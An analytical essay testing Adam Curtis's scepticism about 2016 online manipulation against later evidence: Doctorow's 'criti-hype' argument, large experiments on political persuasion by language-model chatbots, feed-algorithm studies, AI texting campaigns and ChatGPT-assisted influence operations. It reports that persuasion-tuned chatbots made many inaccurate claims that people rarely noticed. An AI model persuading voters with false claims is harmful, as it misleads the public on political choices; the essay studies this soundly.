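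The kind of anger matters because Curtis wanted the opposition to tell Trump's voters that they had a point. That is much harder for a politician to say to people who are angry that their group no longer comes first than to people who are angry about paying for the bankers' mistakes. The word "anger" covers both, so Curtis's use of it makes the votes sound more like a judgment on the 2008 financial crisis than the evidence supports.

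### Voters who had little to be angry about

Most of Trump's voters probably need no special explanation. Mutz found that the overwhelming majority of people voted for the same party in 2012 and 2016. The Republicans among them would have supported almost any Republican nominee. They included well-off people who wanted lower taxes and had done well since the crisis. Curtis overlooks habitual party voting when he claims that "all those people voted because they were angry."

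British pensioners are a problem for the view that anger at austerity explains the Leave vote. The coalition cut benefits for people of working age while state pensions rose, yet older people were more likely to vote Leave. Fetzer answers that many of them had disliked the EU for years. In surveys from 2000 to 2010, about 44% of Britons over 60 thought membership was bad for the country, compared with 25% of younger people. That is a sensible answer, but it means that a large part of the Leave vote came from people who had made up their minds before austerity began.

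### Did the panic hide the anger?

Curtis makes three claims about the losing side: they overrated manipulation, they did so to avoid blame, and this kept them from offering an alternative.

Curtis has good evidence that people overrated the manipulation, at least by psychographic profiling and Russian posts on Twitter. Psychologists can partly explain why. Sacha Altay and Alberto Acerbi surveyed people in Britain and the United States for *People believe misinformation is a threat because they assume others are gullible* (2023). They found that the best predictor of how dangerous someone thought misinformation was their belief that other people, especially strangers, fall for it more easily than they do. Remain voters in London who thought Facebook had fooled people in Sunderland were making this common mistake.

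However, this explanation weakens the second claim, because people can make that mistake without having anything to feel guilty about. To show that liberals were avoiding blame, someone would have to compare people who had a lot to answer for, such as Clinton's campaign staff, with equally disappointed people who didn't, and find that the first group believed more strongly in manipulation. Curtis offers only his own observation of liberals. It may well be right about some politicians and journalists, but he extends it to a whole class of voters, most of whom never had the power to make decisions such as bailing out the banks.

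The third claim is doubtful even as a description of what liberals said. Mutz wrote her study to challenge what she called the "dominant narrative" that Trump won because the working class had been left behind. She quotes an article in The Atlantic saying that many liberals' clearest lesson from the election was that Clinton had ignored those voters. In Britain, Labour fought the 2017 general election on a promise to end austerity and gained 30 seats. Curtis himself made an exception for Bernie Sanders, who he said went and talked to Trump's voters.

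Some liberals did argue against dwelling on economic grievances, but not always because they thought voters had been manipulated. Morgan quotes a CNN column from April 2018 in which the historian Julian Zelizer called the economic explanation a "myth" and urged Democrats to base their 2020 strategy on the truth. Zelizer relied on Mutz's study of status threat, not on a theory about Putin.

Curtis told TIME in February 2021 that amid all the fury "no one was doing anything". But from 2017 until January 2021, Democrats held neither the White House nor the Senate, and a party in that position passes few reforms whatever it talks about. The hours cable news spent on Russia may still have crowded out other subjects. Curtis doesn't provide a count of what Democrats and Remain campaigners talked about, which would help to settle that.

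### Criti-hype

Cory Doctorow, a novelist and technology campaigner, makes a related argument that depends less on guessing at motives. In *Don't believe Obama's Big Tech criti-hype*, an April 2022 post on his blog Pluralistic, he borrows Lee Vinsel's word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a technology company's exaggerated claims about its own power. Barack Obama had just given a speech at Stanford blaming algorithms for the spread of conspiracy theories.

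Doctorow points out that Google and Facebook charge advertisers a premium by promising that their data and software can influence people unusually well. He argues that critics who say Facebook brainwashed the voters are repeating this sales pitch. Curtis similarly told TIME that the companies play up to their image as villains because it makes them feel more powerful.

In Doctorow's view, the companies' real power comes from monopoly. Surveillance helps them find people but doesn't let them control anybody's mind. A seller of cheerleading uniforms can reach cheerleaders, and a seller of quack cures can reach people who already distrust doctors. Monopolies also do damage by capturing their regulators. When people see that regulators failed to stop the opioid epidemic, they have reason to distrust official assurances about vaccines, and conspiracy theorists exploit that distrust. Doctorow thinks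 Obama preferred to blame algorithms because the alternative was to admit his own record of bailing out banks and approving mergers.

If algorithms control minds, governments should supervise the people who run them, but if the problem is monopoly, governments should break up the companies. But Doctorow doesn't show that criti-hype raised the price of ads, and his guess about Obama's motives is no better supported than Curtis's guess about the motives of liberals in general.

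He also underrates small effects. He describes an experiment in which Facebook, without asking, tried to get 61 million users to vote. He says it produced 280,000 extra votes, an effect of 0.39%. He also says that American elections "aren't decided by 0.39% margins", but Trump won Michigan by 0.22% in 2016.

### Wrongs that don't depend on votes

Doctorow calls the same experiment deeply unethical, even though he thinks it barely worked. His view is a good reason not to drop the subject just because the persuasion was weak. Kogan's app took data from millions of people who had never used it, and Russian officers stole private emails. Both acts would have been wrong even if Clinton had won by ten points. Investigating them also didn't prevent anyone from dealing with low wages, since the prosecutors who charged the Russian officers would not otherwise have been working on welfare legislation.

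Critics also complain that Curtis himself persuades by mood and association. Ben Woodhams's parody *The Loving Trap* (2011) mocks him for linking unrelated events. When TIME's interviewer asked about his "meandering arguments" and appeals to emotion, Curtis replied that journalism has to reflect an age that puts feelings first, and that political reporters had become dull by imitating think tanks.

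That is a reasonable defence of his style, and the style doesn't make his conclusions false. Nor does his success at persuading viewers show that Cambridge Analytica's ads worked, because people who choose to watch eight hours of film are much easier to influence than people scrolling past an ad. But his charge that liberals were avoiding blame is about their hidden motives, and he has little evidence for it beyond his own impressions. A viewer who believes it because the footage and music made it feel true is no more careful than the liberals who blamed Putin.

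## Whether persuasion by AI systems weakens the argument

Curtis dismissed the fear of online manipulation in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. In large experiments since then, people have changed their political opinions after talking for a few minutes with a large language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text. Doubts about whether Cambridge Analytica swayed voters may not apply to these systems, because they can argue with people.

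### What Curtis has said about AI

Since *TraumaZone*, his 2022 series on the collapse of the Soviet Union, Curtis has talked about AI partly as a symptom of a culture stuck in the past. In Autre's *God Turn Me Into a Flower*, a conversation with the musician Natalie Mering from about early 2024, he said that AI "has nothing to do with the future". He argued that engineers feed it masses of old culture, which it regurgitates, so people are living in a haunted house. He called himself one of the worst offenders because he makes films out of old footage.

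Curtis came closer to politics in interviews about *Shifty*, his 2025 series on Britain in the 1980s and 1990s. In *Interview with filmaker Adam Curtis* (Lynch, 2025), he suggested that AI might make it possible to manage a society of individualists by identifying and fulfilling millions of separate desires. He called this the dream of "the AI people", whom he distrusts, and found it depressing. The idea resembles his earlier image of Facebook herding piglets.

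In *Adam Curtis Interview on 'Shifty'* (2025), Curtis described a loop of "distraction, extraction" in which people in power provoke users to keep them online. He suggested that the resulting background anxiety might be "a way of managing us", but said he did not mean a conspiracy.

Curtis doesn't discuss whether a chatbot could change someone's vote in any of these interviews. The experiments can test his reasons for doubting Cambridge Analytica, but they can't prove him right or wrong about chatbots.

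### What a conversation can do that an ad can't

A chatbot can respond to a voter's objections, which even a carefully targeted ad can't do. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. A participant objected that cheaper college tuition for undocumented immigrants would strain resources meant for people who had contributed to the community. The chatbot replied that many of the students' families paid local taxes. When the participant said the students still weren't legal residents, the chatbot pointed out that many of them had no legal route to follow, and the participant agreed to hear more.

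The largest experiments on such conversations appeared in the journal *Science* in December 2025. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model instructed to argue for one side, and rated the statement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

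People who talked to a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o ended up 11.8 points closer to the position it argued for than a control group. Between 36% and 42% of that effect remained a month later. Reading a 200-word message by GPT-4.5, another OpenAI model, moved people 6.9 points, and having a conversation with it moved people 3.6 points more than reading the message did.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published at the same time in *Nature*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) mostly tested support for candidates. They ran experiments on the 2024 American presidential election, the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. In the American experiment, more than 2,000 people talked for about six minutes to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely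 Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, according to Bailey and Torres (2025) in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*. Across the experiments, about a third of the effect remained after more than a month.

David Rand, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that the American result was "not a huge effect" but much bigger than he would expect from video ads. The figure is an average movement on a 100-point scale, not the share of people who changed sides. A Trump voter whose rating of Harris rises by four points, from 5 to 9, will still vote for Trump.

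A later series of experiments compared chatbots with skilled people. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and paid them to prepare. The chatbots still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters. The chatbots wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the chatbots to human message length and speed, the chatbots did no better than debaters who had trained against them.

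Five to ten months later, however, the chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### Profiling adds little, but argument works

Hackenburg and Tappin's team also tested how much more persuasive a chatbot became when it had information about the person. For some methods, they gave it the person's starting opinion and reasons. For others, they also gave it nine facts such as age, gender, ideology and party. On average, personalization added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than one point.

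This is good evidence for Curtis's doubt about profiling, but it doesn't directly test what Cambridge Analytica sold, because the researchers did not report using personality traits. Even a chatbot with no profile could read whatever the person typed, so a profile may add little because people will tell a chatbot what bothers them. That would still weaken the case for buying profiles.

Facts mattered much more. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Some techniques from psychology, such as recasting an argument to suit the listener's moral values, worked less well than that basic instruction. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 replies would be most persuasive, and had the chatbot send that one. For freely available models, this added 2.3 points to an effect of 7.3.

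Machines can change political opinions, but it isn't clear that Curtis ever doubted this. He objected to treating voters as weak, and he wanted Trump's opponents to talk to his voters. Someone who changes their mind after hearing answers to their objections doesn't seem especially weak, and the experiments suggest that talking to the other side is worthwhile.

Many of the answers were false. Fact-checking rated 81% of 466,769 claims accurate, but the accuracy of the March 2025 version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to rely on facts. A chatbot that combined everything that raised persuasiveness would move people an estimated 15.9 points, with 30% of its claims inaccurate. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) notes that the inaccuracies in the *Nature* experiments were worst when chatbots supported right-wing positions.

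Lying doesn't seem to make AI systems more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. But people weren't good at noticing falsehoods. In the experiments with debaters, whether people thought their partner had lied had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were false. People who respond to the number of reasons, true or not, are easier to mislead than the voters Curtis describes, who knew what they were angry about.

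### What feed algorithms change

Most people encounter politics online by scrolling through feeds, not by arguing with a chatbot. Experiments on feed algorithms are relevant to how much the platforms added to voters' anger, a question Curtis left open.

The first large experiments support Curtis's skepticism. During the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta switched some Facebook and Instagram users from the usual ranked feed to one that showed the newest posts first. IDDP's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports that these users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. Their political attitudes did not change. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown* reports that attitudes also did not change when the researchers cut reshared posts or posts from like-minded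 sources.

An experiment on X, formerly Twitter, had a different result. In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues assigned nearly 5,000 American users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). People who switched to the ranked feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Trump unacceptable. The researchers detected no change in which party people identified with.

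Switching the ranked feed off did not reverse these shifts. The feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and Gauthier and colleagues found that users kept following those accounts afterwards. That makes the 2020 result less reassuring, since the Meta researchers had only switched the algorithm off. Facebook's feed could have changed users' views years earlier without the experiment detecting it. But Facebook's feed may also have had less effect than X's, since X's algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted traditional news outlets.

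In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a language model to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days. Some saw more posts hostile to the other party or to democracy, and others saw fewer. The reordering affected how participants felt about the other party, and seeing more hostile posts immediately made participants sadder and angrier.

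Curtis can still say that the anger of 2016 came first, since none of these experiments goes back that far. But he can't assume that a feed algorithm only reflects what its users already feel. A feed that makes immigration and crime seem more pressing could affect what angry people vote about, even if they have good reason to be angry about something else.

### Getting voters to talk

The chatbot experiments don't test the hardest part of a campaign's job, which is getting voters to engage at all. Researchers paid people to talk to a chatbot, whereas a voter can ignore one. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, participants also knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out.

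Chen and colleagues ran ads on Meta's platforms offering people a dollar to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the ad, 73 (about 0.9%) had a conversation in which they made at least two statements. In a separate survey experiment, a chatbot raised support for a policy by about 13 percentage points immediately and by 5 points five weeks later.

If every voter in a state saw the ad, 0.9% talked to the chatbot and 5% of those switched sides, the chatbot would change about 0.04% of votes. Trump's opponents needed to switch 0.38% of votes to win Wisconsin in 2016, more than eight times as much. Even the immediate 13-point effect would change only about 0.12%, roughly what they needed in Michigan. These estimates are probably too high, because the survey participants were more willing to engage than the people who came through the ads.

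Chen and colleagues estimated that chatbots could win a vote for $48 to $74, compared with $100 for video ads. The comparison heavily favours the chatbot, because the researchers assumed that it would work as well in real life as in the survey, but that an ad would have only 1% of its survey effect. The median estimate from the experts they consulted was 14%, which would lower the price of a vote won by ads to about $7.

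Chen and colleagues' chatbots were only about as persuasive as ads. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared seven newer models with standard campaign ads and found that the models changed attitudes more. But even these models can't persuade people who don't reply to them.

Campaigns have now tried using chatbots to persuade real voters. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal judge Chris Taylor had a chatbot text more than 1.1 million undecided voters. Just over 10,000 responded, according to the group's figures in Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). That is again about 0.9%. If every reply had led to a full conversation with a five-point effect, the chatbot would have won Taylor about 500 votes in a race she won easily.

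The texts themselves may have mattered more. Ordinary campaign texts raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points in the 2018 midterms, according to Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly, study finds*. At that rate, 1.1 million texts would bring out about 2,750 extra voters, though some would vote for the other side.

Companies were selling the same service for the 2026 midterms. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, one of these companies, said it had sent 2.5 million texts that year and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, some lasting hours (Javaid, 2026, *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*). Those figures show that a few people will talk to a campaign's chatbot at length, but not that any of them changed their vote.

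### Operations that used ChatGPT

A foreign influence campaign can also use a language model only to write material that other people spread. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian campaigns of this kind, The Record reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (October 2026). OpenAI said the Iranian operators posed as seven invented journalists, and that about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names. The operators' AI-written comments on social media appeared to draw little attention.

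OpenAI said the Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America with apparently unwitting local staff, and used ChatGPT to forge supposedly leaked documents. Some of their claims spread far enough that officials denied them.

An official denial doesn't show that any voter believed the claim. Faked leaks loosely resemble the stolen emails of 2016, which reached voters who never saw Russia's fake accounts. Curtis's doubts about targeting don't apply to faked leaks, because their makers don't need to know anything about individual voters.

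### Who would control the persuasion

If chatbots do come to influence elections, the consequences will depend on who controls them. Rival campaigns can use similar ones, and much of the effect would then probably cancel out. North Dakota and California require campaigns to tell people when they are texting with a virtual assistant, but disclosure may not make the assistant less persuasive. Chen and colleagues found that a chatbot was equally persuasive whether it identified itself as a human or an AI.

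A foreign state can build a persuasive chatbot without permission from an American company. Hackenburg and Tappin's team took a free model small enough to run on a laptop and trained it to be at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. But the state would still have to get voters to talk to its chatbot.

The companies that make popular assistants don't have that problem, because hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. With a five-point effect, about one Wisconsin voter in 13 would have had to talk to a chatbot to change the state's result in 2016. The texting campaigns have reached a far smaller share of voters than that, but an assistant that people already consult could reach that many.

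Hackenburg and Wagner's team say that a company could influence such contests by deciding which positions its models will argue for, even if every campaign had equal access to them, though the team did not observe this happening. Warnings like this can turn into criti-hype because they make the companies sound powerful. But researchers outside the AI companies have measured how persuasive chatbots are, whereas claims about Cambridge Analytica's power rested on its own sales pitch.

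Curtis's remark about a society managed by Peter Thiel and Elon Musk is closer to this danger than anything he said about Cambridge Analytica. The danger would also be hard to detect. Researchers could count the Russian posts in people's Twitter feeds because the posts were public. They can test an AI assistant by asking it questions. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes researchers who did this to compare an assistant's answers about two Georgia Senate candidates. But researchers can't see what an assistant has told anyone else.
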